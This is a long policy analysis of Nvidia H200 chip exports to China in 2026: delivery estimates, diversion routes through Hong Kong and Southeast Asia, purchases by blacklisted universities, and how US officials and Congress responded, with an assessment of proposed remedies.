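In August the Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. In early November one of Reuters' sources said that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the past few months. ByteDance and Tencent are probably among them. If "several" means three to five companies, the total is 30,000 to 50,000, but any figure above 20,000 relies on the Reuters source alone.

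It is less clear where the chips are. Summarising the same Financial Times report, Tom's Hardware writes that they entered mainland China, while The Next Web suggests that they may not have. Three people told Reuters that China had let some H200s in, so at least part of the total is probably on the mainland.

The Chinese government reportedly wants companies to keep most of their US-licensed chips outside the mainland, and regulators have pointed them to Hong Kong. Engineers in Beijing or Shenzhen can use computers there remotely, so a company could use thousands of H200s without any appearing in mainland import statistics. However, Hong Kong may not have enough electricity for many of them, according to Tom's Hardware.

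### Approvals compared with deliveries

Ten thousand chips would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. They would make up 13% of the 75,000-chip cap reported for each buyer, or 10% if the Financial Times is right that the cap is 100,000. The table compares the low and high estimates of total deliveries with the larger reported numbers.

| Quantity | Chips | 20,000 delivered | 50,000 delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
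| Chinese orders reported in January | 2,000,000 | 1% | 2.5% |
| Ten buyers at the 75,000 cap | 750,000 | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| Nvidia chips with US approval by 11 May | About 580,000 | 3.4% | 8.6% |
| Beijing's conditional clearances in January | More than 400,000 | Under 5% | Under 12.5% |
| Beijing's reported limit in July | Fewer than 200,000 | Over 10% | Over 25% |

Beijing's limit was much tighter than the American one. Split equally among ten buyers, it would allow each fewer than 20,000 chips, about a quarter of what the United States would allow. While Beijing's limit was in place, raising or lowering the American cap would have made little difference to deliveries.

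### The stock in Hong Kong

Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, awaiting shipment to the mainland. In August, Nvidia was reportedly holding around 500,000 H200s that it had built largely for Chinese customers. These are probably mostly the same chips.

The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony. If very few H200s had reached Hong Kong by 14 July, more than 35,000 a week must have arrived over the next 16 weeks. Nvidia could supply that many, but Kessler may have counted only chips that had reached their buyers.

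US export rules treat Hong Kong like the mainland, so moving the chips there already required licences. The stock of 600,000 chips is slightly larger than the total BIS had approved for Nvidia by 11 May. Later approvals could easily cover the difference, but Nvidia would still have shipped nearly everything it had permission to ship to Hong Kong, and most of those chips could not go on to the mainland. Under the January rule and tariff, the chips would also have gone through the United States and incurred a 25% duty. At an assumed $30,000 each, the stock is worth $18 billion and the duty would be $4.5 billion. That is a lot to pay on chips with no permission to enter the mainland, which is a reason to treat the 600,000 figure with some caution.

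### What Nvidia's accounts add

H200 sales to China reportedly made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July. Nvidia (2026) reported $89.0 billion of data-centre revenue for that quarter, so 1% would be $890 million. At $30,000 a chip, that is at most just under 30,000 chips.

This fits Kessler's "very few", but it would also fit Nvidia shipping a first batch of 20,000 in July. The company is now so large that a percentage of its revenue can't show whether it shipped a few hundred H200s or many thousands.

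Judging by its accounts, Nvidia almost certainly hadn't sold most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong by late July, unless it sold them through distributors and its accounts attribute those sales to another country. Selling all of them to Chinese customers would have brought in about a fifth of the quarter's data-centre revenue.

On 26 August, a week after news of the first deliveries, Nvidia told investors that its forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China. Nvidia may still have expected some sales, since a company that can't predict Beijing's approvals has good reason to leave sales that depend on them out of its forecast.

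Stanciuc reports that on 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on an earnings call that the company had stopped selling licensed Hopper chips to China. The H200 is a Hopper chip. It is unclear why Nvidia stopped, whether it plans to resume, and what will happen to the chips in Hong Kong. Any that distributors already own could still reach Chinese customers.

### Whether any chips reached New Matrix or Maginfra

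Neither firm appears in the published accounts of H200 deliveries, but those accounts count chips by buyer, so either firm could have handled chips without being named. If New Matrix had built servers for ByteDance, for example, the chips would be counted as ByteDance's. Such an arrangement is plausible, because Nvidia's general counsel has said that Chinese companies asked to use the two firms as "facilitators".

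According to the delivery figures, at most about 50,000 licensed H200s had been delivered by early November, enough for 6,250 servers. The two firms together could have handled no more than that under the licences, and they may well have handled none.

Nvidia's delivery records could settle the question, because the company or its distributor must know where each shipment went. Chinese customs declarations would also help, but Beijing doesn't publish them. Chinese procurement notices have revealed several other purchases of Nvidia chips, but they are unlikely to list New Matrix as a buyer because private companies don't have to publish what they buy.

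### Aivres and the data centres of Southeast Asia

The largest documented route runs through Aivres, the California server maker in which Inspur reportedly held a 33% stake. In September 2026, The New York Times reported that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips, which the H200 policy doesn't cover.

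The newspaper reviewed thousands of shipping records, along with corporate documents and supply contracts, according to Asia Times. Its reporters also visited sites on both sides of the Pacific and interviewed more than a dozen people, including current and former officials, industry executives and analysts. The reporters found that the servers' end customers were Chinese and included ByteDance and Alibaba.

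A shipping record normally lists the exporter, the importer, and the description and value of the goods. That is enough to add up Aivres's sales, but it doesn't show who logs in to a server after delivery. The contracts and interviews help identify those users, though they would miss a customer whose contract the reporters never saw. The $5.6 billion total is a minimum, since vague descriptions and missing records would both make it too low.

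Most of this trade may have been legal. Aivres isn't on the Entity List, so Nvidia could sell to it even though it couldn't sell to Inspur. The servers then went to countries outside China, where Chinese companies could use them remotely. An Nvidia spokesman said the company doesn't support diversion and sells only to well-known partners that help it comply with export rules. But in November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that some Aivres servers with Blackwell chips had gone from Southeast Asia to China, which would require a US licence.

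New guidance may have closed part of this route after the period the newspaper studied. In May 2026 BIS told chipmakers they need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company itself is. Whether the guidance covers Aivres depends on who owns it now. Some Chinese commentators say a state-owned company, China Greatwall Technology Group, has taken full control, but they cite no official announcement.

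CBS News has reported on two Chinese-owned buyers in California. A sale inside the United States isn't normally an export, so a buyer there can often get chips without a licence and needs one only to send them to a restricted place or customer.

Analysts suspect that Maginfra is linked to Inspur. If they are right, Inspur's wider network already had access to much better chips than the H200 through Aivres. An approved assembler could also give it a lawful way to put Nvidia chips in data centres on the mainland.

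### Purchases by blacklisted universities

Chinese public institutions often publish what they buy, including purchases that US rules are meant to prevent. Baptista (2026) reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 for the Reuters report *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. One record, dated 21 October, concerns two H200s for Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. The university has been on the US Entity List since 2001.

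Its management school agreed to pay 874,700 yuan, about $123,000, to a little-known supplier called Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology. The purchase included only two chips, compared with ByteDance's 10,000. But the H200 policy excludes Entity List organisations, so someone probably either diverted licensed chips or brought in others without a licence.

EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier for Two Nvidia H200* (2026) notes that the purchase record doesn't confirm that the cards were delivered or where they came from. But Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before announcing the winner, so the supplier likely had access to the chips.

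In January the university's cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each. As of May, Nvidia still hadn't delivered any H200s under the new policy, so those servers must have been outside China or contained chips that arrived some other way. The October purchase, however, came after the first licensed deliveries, so its date doesn't rule out a leak from an approved firm.

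At these rental prices, a forbidden user also needs to own little hardware. One of the January contracts cost 441,700 yuan, or about 11 yuan ($1.50) per chip per hour if the servers were available around the clock. Another public buyer, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, selected a supplier that listed Nvidia's H800 at 10 yuan an hour. At the H200 rate, the price of one of the October cards would rent a chip continuously for about four and a half years. Someone inspecting the university's own computer rooms would not find the rented chips.

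Other institutions bought older chips. Beihang University, which also works closely with China's aerospace and defence industries, bought four A800s in April for 489,000 yuan, and Shenzhen University bought three H100s in September for 769,800 yuan. A separate CNN investigation, quoted in Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026), found that at least six blacklisted universities had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years. Two with known military ties had done so in the last few months. Some of these purchases may be those Reuters found.

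### How complete the procurement records are

C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese government contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 and found universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, an average of about $30,000 each. The count includes only chips that the contracts mention explicitly. According to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), buyers often place restricted processors inside large orders that cover many products and vendors. Chips in such an order would not be counted if the contract listed only a "computing server."

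Procurement records can also overstate what buyers received. The business-intelligence firm WireScreen examined 3,800 records on high-end chips and computing from 2019 to 2025 and found about 500 instances of Chinese military units trying to obtain Nvidia chips, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. A request for bids is good evidence of demand, but the buyer may have received no offers, accepted a Chinese substitute or cancelled the purchase.

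The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* reports that since 2022 at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia named as partners had won bids to supply organisations on the Entity List with military ties, including a unit of the People's Liberation Army. Some tenders specified Nvidia chips, but the records didn't show that every deal included Nvidia products. A partner could have won a contract for storage or networking equipment instead.

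Procurement notices can prove that restricted chips are for sale inside China, but they are a poor measure of how many there are because secret military purchases won't appear in public records.

### Smuggled chips

C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Investigators can use this method to find smuggled chips that were declared accurately in one country and then sent on, but not chips that were labeled as something else.

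Loan filings recently exposed hardware that the trade data hadn't. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) describes how Bloomberg found a Blackwell rack at a Shanghai data centre after a company pledged it as security for a loan. The filing gave a serial number, and a public warranty database showed that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had built the rack. Its route to China is unclear. Another company at the site had listed 32 H200 servers when it borrowed money in late 2025, months before the first licensed deliveries.

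Prices offer a rough check on whether licensed chips have been diverted in large numbers. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. Large-scale diversion of H200s should have pushed the price down. But demand for AI computing grew over the same year, so a smaller diversion could have occurred without lowering the price.

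### Where the larger flow lies

The records measure different things over different periods, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of scale.

| Record | What it counted | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Industry sources on licensed H200s | 20,000 to 50,000 chips by November 2026, worth $0.6–1.5 billion at $30,000 each | The assembler and the end user |
| Shipping records and contracts for Aivres | At least $5.6 billion of exports, April 2024 to February 2026 | Later movements and undisclosed remote users |
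| Import data for Megaspeed | $4.6 billion, 2022 to 2025 | Where the hardware went after import |
| Trade data on diverted shipments | $13.4 million, 2023 to 2025 | Mislabelled goods |
| University contracts | $1.7 million, July 2025 to January 2026 | Private buyers and chips inside larger orders |

Megaspeed, the Singapore company now on the Entity List, was reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Adding its imports to Aivres's exports could count some servers twice, because Megaspeed may have bought servers from Aivres.

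Even the high estimate for licensed H200s is about a quarter of Aivres's exports by value. The gap in computing power is probably wider, because much of what Aivres sold was newer. If its Blackwell computers cost $50,000 per chip, $3 billion in sales would cover 60,000 chips. Based on the B200's performance score, those chips would match about 137,000 H200s, almost three times the high estimate of licensed deliveries.

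On this evidence, Chinese companies have so far obtained far more Nvidia computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia than through licensed H200 imports. Most of the hardware in those data centres may have stayed where Aivres delivered it, so this doesn't mean that more chips physically entered China that way. The smuggling totals are tiny by comparison, but smugglers try to stay out of records, so the real flow could be many times larger.

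Chinese companies also buy weaker Nvidia products that comply with the export rules. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards with a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is more than the value of all the H200s in Hong Kong, though orders can far exceed deliveries. About 1% of the two million H200s that Chinese companies had ordered by January had arrived by August.

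The approved firms could still become important if Nvidia resumed sales and Beijing allowed the chips into the mainland. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would be worth more than three times the exports traced to Aivres, and someone on the mainland would have to build them into about 75,000 servers.

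## How the government, Nvidia, Congress and China responded

Neither the Commerce Department nor Nvidia has publicly explained who runs New Matrix, where it works or who its customers are. Both answered The New York Times with general statements. No public report through early December 2026 says BIS suspended, revoked or reopened the approval of New Matrix or Maginfra. Congress did more, but it focused mostly on a larger scandal from the same weeks, over Nvidia's chief executive and chip smuggling through Southeast Asia.

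### The reply from BIS

A BIS spokesman told the newspaper that the bureau carefully reviews all applications for national security risks, Times of AI reports. He also said BIS had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026.

The claim about careful review directly addresses the criticism, but nobody outside the government can check it. The two figures are more concrete, but they mostly concern what happens after something has gone wrong.

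The 2025 penalties predate the January 2026 rule, so none of them can involve an H200 licensed for China under it. Penalties also tend to come years after the sale. In July 2025 the design-software company Cadence agreed to pay BIS about $95 million, partly over sales between 2015 and 2021 to a customer that was an alias for a Chinese military university. BIS did not notice the front in time to prevent those sales.

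Large penalties could still improve vetting indirectly, because exporters that fear a fine have more reason to check their customers and fill in their certifications honestly. But the $324 million in penalties was the total for exporters in all industries, and Nvidia's data-centre business took in about that much every eight hours in the quarter to July 2026. The threat is weaker still for a company like New Matrix, which has no known assets in the United States for BIS to collect from.

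The new officers are more relevant, though BIS keeps enforcement separate from licensing, so hiring investigators doesn't add people to read applications. Enforcement staff also carry out end-use checks and can pass what they know to licensing officers. If BIS sent some of the 90 to Beijing, or had them search Chinese company records, they could help with vetting. Their start dates also matter, because an officer hired in the autumn could not have looked at New Matrix before BIS approved it "earlier this year". It would be more useful to know how many of the two dozen approved firms US officials visited or researched in Chinese before approving them.

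BIS defended itself again on 20 November, the day after the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the bureau's licence records. A spokesperson said the records showed a "long track record of transparency with Congress" on H200 licensing, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). BIS may have been transparent with Congress, but the public saw the records only because the committee's chairman released them, and they stop in May.

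### The reply from Nvidia

Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo told the newspaper that "it makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology". He added that China had strictly limited H200 imports in favour of its own chips.

The argument about the military is that armed forces don't want equipment that a rival could stop supplying, or that might contain a hidden means of spying on them or switching it off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that the H20 might contain such "backdoors", which Nvidia denied. China also makes its own AI chips, which its military could use instead, though they are weaker.

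Procurement records are the main evidence on the other side, because they suggest that Chinese institutions, including military units, saw reason to buy Nvidia chips. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) adds to the cases that Reuters and C4ADS found, and WireScreen counted about 500 attempts by Chinese military units to obtain the chips.

Both sets of evidence can be right, because an organization can use a chip without depending on it. For example, a university laboratory could train a model on eight rented H200s and then run it on Chinese processors, so it would still have a working model if the United States cut off the supply. The known purchases are small, often a handful of chips, which is consistent with Rizzo's claim that the military doesn't rely on Nvidia, but not with the stronger conclusion that the military has no interest in H200s.

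Rizzo's argument is also in tension with the case for selling the chips. According to Caputo and Curi, Jensen Huang persuaded Trump and Lutnick that the sales serve national security because they discourage China from developing alternatives and keep it dependent on the United States. Nvidia has therefore argued both that China will come to depend on its chips and that China's military won't. Both could be true if civilian companies depend on Nvidia while the armed forces avoid it, but that requires a fairly clean line between civilian and military computing, which China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to blur.

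The point about Chinese import limits is much better supported. Chinese companies had received at most about 50,000 licensed H200s by early November, so any error in approving New Matrix has probably done little harm so far. But Beijing kept the numbers down for its own industrial reasons, and it could decide to allow more imports.

Neither argument addresses what Nvidia knew about the two firms, which it named on its own licence applications. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported in October that US officials had highlighted gaps in the company's due diligence over smuggling.

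On 20 November Nvidia issued a narrower statement, saying that its "limited shipments" under the H200 programme were legal and authorised by BIS. That is probably true. It would be true even if BIS had vetted every recipient badly, unless BIS had granted a licence based on a false or incomplete application.

### Whether BIS acted on the approvals

BIS could have suspended or revoked a licence, removed one of the two firms from it, demanded more information, or put a firm on the Entity List or Unverified List. Additions to those lists appear in the Federal Register, but the other measures normally stay between BIS and the exporter, so the lack of an announcement is only moderate evidence that BIS did nothing. However, a spokesman asked about empty offices would have had an obvious reason to mention a suspension, and the published accounts of the reply do not mention one.

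A suspension would have disrupted little for much of the year. The licence entries in the records that the House committee released are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes. As of May, BIS could have withdrawn an approval before any chips had shipped.

The approvals became less important in November, when Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China "despite prior approvals", as PBS News paraphrases its spokesperson. Nvidia therefore regards at least some licences as still valid and could presumably use them again. It isn't public whether those include any that name New Matrix or Maginfra.

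There is no sign of criminal proceedings either. As of 8 November nobody had faced charges over the approvals, 彭 reports.

### China's response

No Chinese official appears to have commented publicly on New Matrix or Maginfra, and neither company responded to the newspaper. Chinese officials have generally said little about H200 purchases. When Trump announced the sales in December 2025, a foreign ministry spokesman said only that China favoured mutual benefit through cooperation.

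Beijing's silence isn't very informative. It has discouraged companies from buying H200s, so it has no strong reason to defend two small firms that hoped to handle them. A denial would also draw attention to rules it prefers to give companies in private. Chinese authorities hold New Matrix's tax and beneficial-ownership records, so they could settle several of the open questions.

*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described Beijing's limits on H200 imports in August. The limits predate the reporting on both firms, so they are not a response to it. They do affect the firms, because an assembler based in Beijing has less work if most of the servers have to run in Hong Kong or abroad.

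### Separating three controversies

The New Matrix article appeared during a crisis over Megaspeed, the Singapore company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware. US intelligence agencies reportedly suspected a former Megaspeed executive of spying for China, and reports emerged that Huang had had an undisclosed relationship with her. Huang, who disputes that she was a Chinese agent, resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November.

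Meanwhile, federal prosecutors were pursuing cases over smuggled chips. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes seemingly legitimate companies, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. Nvidia has received subpoenas in criminal cases as a witness, not as their focus, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

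Smuggling means moving chips without the licence they need, whereas BIS reportedly gave New Matrix and Maginfra permission to handle them. The two problems could overlap if an approved firm passed its chips to a forbidden user, but no public evidence shows that either firm did. It is therefore misleading to count every measure from these weeks as a response to the empty offices.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What it mainly concerned |
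|---|---|---|
| 5 November | Trump approves action against suspected diversion | Megaspeed and similar companies |
| 7 November | The New York Times publishes its findings on New Matrix | H200 approvals |
| 12 November | Huang resigns | His relationship with the former Megaspeed executive |
| 19 November | A BIS rule on remote access takes effect | Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres |
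| 19 November | The House Foreign Affairs Committee releases licence records | H200 approvals, including applications that name both firms |
| 1–3 December | Congress questions Nvidia executives | Smuggling, Megaspeed and Huang, with some questions on the two firms |
| 17 December | Lutnick is due to testify | Commerce's handling of export controls |

Trump made his decision on 5 November, two days before the article was published, so it can't have been a reaction to the article. Caputo and Curi report that he had already approved such action in May and August. This time, Lutnick reportedly warned that it would start a trade war. Six unnamed sources said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick about it, which a Commerce spokesperson denied.

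The remote-access rule was not a response to the investigation, although it is the measure most easily mistaken for one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters and data centres to investigate whether people in China and other restricted countries have direct or indirect "ownership or control" of their customers. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

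That would help expose a Chinese owner behind a Singaporean data centre. It would do little about New Matrix, which is already known to be Chinese, because the important question there is which Chinese companies are behind it. Still, the rule shows that BIS is willing to make exporters check who controls a company as well as who owns its shares, and BIS could require the same checks for recipients in China.

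Bessent came closest to linking the controversies. In mid-November he asked whether Nvidia had ignored warning signs about shell companies funnelling chips to China, and wanted answers from its board and outside lawyers within ten days, according to *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). Shell companies suggest a smuggling network more than an approved assembler. Nvidia has since set up a board committee on national security and export compliance, according to *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (China Money Network, 2026). The committee could ask who proposed New Matrix and how Nvidia vetted it.

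### What Congress has done

Representative Brian Mast released the licence records on 19 November, the most direct response to the approvals so far. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which he chairs, calls the release the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the 2018 export control law. Without it, the public would have only unnamed sources for the claim that applications named the two firms.

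Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, agreed to closed-door sessions with the committee on 1 and 2 December. In his interview, Teter described Chinese companies' requests to use the two firms. Nvidia executives answered questions for about 25 hours that week, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia’s China-Related Chip Risks* (2026).

Huang testified publicly on 3 December at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing *Protecting America's AI Advantage*. In his opening statement, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, listed "chip smuggling, third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds", but did not mention the firms that BIS had approved. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asking how Huang had put national security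 at risk and "why our government let him do that". Her question about the government is closer to the licensing problem than Scott's list, though it covers far more than two assemblers.

At the hearing, some senators accused Huang of lying about Nvidia's chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Scott's demand that Nvidia preserve documents may matter more than the accusations for the New Matrix question. It covers all records relating to the committee's inquiry, "no matter how tangential", which should include correspondence about the firm.

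Huang can explain Nvidia's decision to put New Matrix on an application, but BIS's reasons for approving it have to come from Commerce, and the Senate has had more trouble getting that testimony. On 19 November Scott said he expected Lutnick and Kessler to testify in early December, and agreed to Senator John Kennedy's request to invite Bessent too. Lutnick then withdrew from a hearing planned for 10 December. Scott called this "troubling and potentially telling" and said he was prepared to compel him to appear. Hours later, a White House official said Lutnick would accept a new date, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

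The hearing is now set for 17 December, and Lutnick is due to testify under oath. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has asked that the hearing be public and that her committee join it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing* (2026).

Lutnick will probably face questions on many other subjects, including Megaspeed and the business his former firm, Cantor Fitzgerald, has done with data-centre companies in Southeast Asia. Senators could still learn a lot about New Matrix by asking whether anyone visited it, whom its application named as the end user, and whether another department objected.

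### Publishing the names of approved firms

The 2018 law that keeps licence information confidential also lets the Commerce Secretary release it in the national interest, so BIS could publish the names of approved firms without a new law.

The best argument for publishing the approved firms' names is that outsiders could then investigate them. Reuters identified Maginfra in July, and by September reporters had found its unused office. Researchers who read Chinese could investigate the ten or so approved firms that remain unidentified, at no cost to the government. Officials might also check their own work more carefully if they expected outsiders to check it.

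Companies have legitimate reasons to want secrecy. Competitors would learn from a published list who was buying computing power and roughly how much. The list could also expose Chinese buyers to pressure from Beijing, which wants them to use domestic chips, and some might turn to unlicensed suppliers. BIS could reduce these problems by publishing names and roles without quantities, or by naming only the assemblers and distributors. The public knows least about those firms, and outsiders have the most reason to scrutinize them because they are intermediaries.

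Publication after approval also comes late. If shipments had not been held up, a firm could have received thousands of chips in the two months between when Maginfra was named and the visit to its office.

### Site visits before approval

BIS can visit firms before approving them but is not required to. Making these visits mandatory for the two dozen approved firms would cost little compared with the value of the chips. At $30,000 per chip, a single buyer's quota of 75,000 would be worth about $2.25 billion.

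Nvidia has shown that a supplier can do much of this work itself. Under pressure from Washington, it sent staff to customers' data centres, verified contracts and interviewed end users, then cut its list of authorised customers in Asia by more than half, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*, which cites the Financial Times. Nvidia may have dropped some customers for incomplete paperwork or because they weren't worth the trouble, so the cut doesn't mean that half of them were shell companies. But since Nvidia could send staff to inspect those customers, it could presumably also have inspected an industrial park in Beijing.

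American officials need the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation to visit firms in China, which gives a firm time to rent desks and hire people to pose as staff. Private investigators don't need this cooperation, but they run a greater personal risk. In 2023 Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due-diligence company, and detained five employees. An exporter's own inspectors have a conflict of interest, because their employer wants the sale to go ahead.

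Inspectors would learn more by visiting the place where workers would assemble the servers, then calling the customer who would receive them. If they saw only New Matrix's registered address, they might reject a genuine firm that worked elsewhere. They would also learn nothing about a firm's owners from seeing a well-equipped workshop.

### Restoring or widening the Affiliates Rule

The rule extending Entity List restrictions to majority-owned affiliates was due to return on 10 November 2026, but its return is unconfirmed. Its advantages are that BIS would not have to list subsidiaries one at a time and that exporters would find an ownership percentage relatively simple to apply.

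Restoring it could harm relations with China, because Beijing could respond by bringing back its own suspended controls on rare earths, which American manufacturers need. Trump met Xi again in November 2026, when neither side had much interest in reopening the dispute.

On the known facts, the rule would miss New Matrix and Maginfra, even if the threshold were lowered to 25%. BIS could widen the rule to cover control, which would close the gap for private equity. But applying it to New Matrix would require establishing who controls the company, which the public records don't show.

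A broader rule that restricted firms for sharing staff or patents with a listed company would catch more front companies. It would also catch many ordinary businesses, because many of China's server engineers must have worked at Inspur.

### Review of licences by Congress

Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would treat exports of advanced chips to China somewhat like arms sales. Commerce would notify Congress before issuing a licence, and lawmakers would have 30 days to try to block it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026 by a large majority.

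The approvals up to May came from only 21 applications, so Congress could realistically review each one. Committee staff have access to intelligence that reporters lack, and a department overruled within the government could take its objections to them. Congress now gets the information too late to change the decision, and a 2025 reporting law mainly covers applications to supply companies already on the Entity List or Military End-User List, neither of which includes New Matrix.

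Congress would find it much harder to block a licence than to read one, because it would have to pass a joint resolution, which the president could veto. It has never stopped an arms sale this way. The effect would come mostly from embarrassment. Critics can also fairly object that lawmakers would bring party politics and lobbying into decisions about individual companies, and that honest buyers would wait longer.

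Staff also might not have spotted these firms. The committee called them possible fronts in November, after The New York Times published its findings on both.

### Location checks built into chips

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill from 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with location verification and to report signs of diversion. Unlike inspections, these checks would work continuously on hundreds of thousands of chips, without anyone having to ask the Chinese government for access.

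Location checks could detect servers licensed for Malaysia that end up in Shanghai. They are poorly suited to this case, where the concern is a transfer within China or remote use. Nvidia's existing software also doesn't appear to support the H200.

The checks might also reduce legal sales. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia about the H20, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Beijing could treat a mandatory check as proof of its suspicions.

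### Ending H200 sales

Ending the sales would remove the need to vet Chinese assemblers. Nvidia has already paused them, but only voluntarily. The SAFE Chips Act, which senators introduced in December 2025, would have required the Commerce Department, for 30 months, to block sales of chips better than those China could already buy.

Supporters of a ban can argue that it would cost Nvidia little, because H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July. They can also argue that even careful conditions won't achieve much if officials can't verify who ends up with the chips.

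The main argument against a ban is that sales keep Chinese developers on American technology. Evidence from 2026 weakens this argument. Beijing has held back most of the chips, and James reports that Chinese chips have cornered the domestic market. But Chinese suppliers were also sold out, one technology executive told the Financial Times, and some buyers were considering weaker chips. In such a shortage, an additional H200 mostly adds to China's total computing power rather than displacing a Chinese chip. That further weakens the argument against a ban and strengthens the security case for one.

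A better objection to a ban is that Chinese companies get more Nvidia computing power from foreign data centres than from licensed H200s. A ban might close the channel with the most paperwork but leave larger ones open, depending on how well BIS enforces the remote-access rule. It also wouldn't affect chips that Chinese buyers already have.

The administration shows little sign of wanting a ban. "We have all the rules we need," Bessent said on 15 November. "We just need them enforced." Five days later he said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. Bloomberg reported in mid-November that a bipartisan bill on AI chips and chipmaking equipment could pass Congress within weeks, but its passage had not been confirmed by early December. Tighter limits on chips and equipment might not change how BIS checks an assembler.

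### What each remedy would have caught

The table shows how each remedy would apply to the known facts about the four firms. For Yindun and Jiatang, the only known facts are the ownership ties, since nobody has reported a problem with their premises.

| Remedy | New Matrix | Maginfra | Yindun and Jiatang | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing names | Yes, once outsiders looked | Yes, once outsiders looked | Yes, once outsiders looked | After approval |
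| Site visits | Probably, if the unit was already bare | Possibly, since the room had furniture | Probably not | Before approval |
| Affiliates Rule at 50% | No, on the known facts | No, on the known facts | Only if listed suppliers own half or more | Before approval |
| Affiliates Rule widened to control | Only if Wise Road controls it | Only if Inspur controls it | Only if listed suppliers control them | Before approval |
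| Review by Congress | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Before the licence |
| Location checks | No | No | No | Only after a chip had left its licensed area |
| Ending H200 sales | Blocked, not flagged | Blocked, not flagged | Blocked, not flagged | Before any application |

Publishing names is the only one of these measures that would probably have flagged all four firms, but only after BIS had made its decision. A simpler check would have been to require every Chinese assembler or buyer to submit a list of its owners, and to have someone search for them in the Chinese registers. BIS would probably then have found the Wise Road connection and the military suppliers before approving anyone, though the Inspur link might have needed a patent search as well. BIS could require the ownership list in its licence applications without waiting for Congress or for permission from Beijing.
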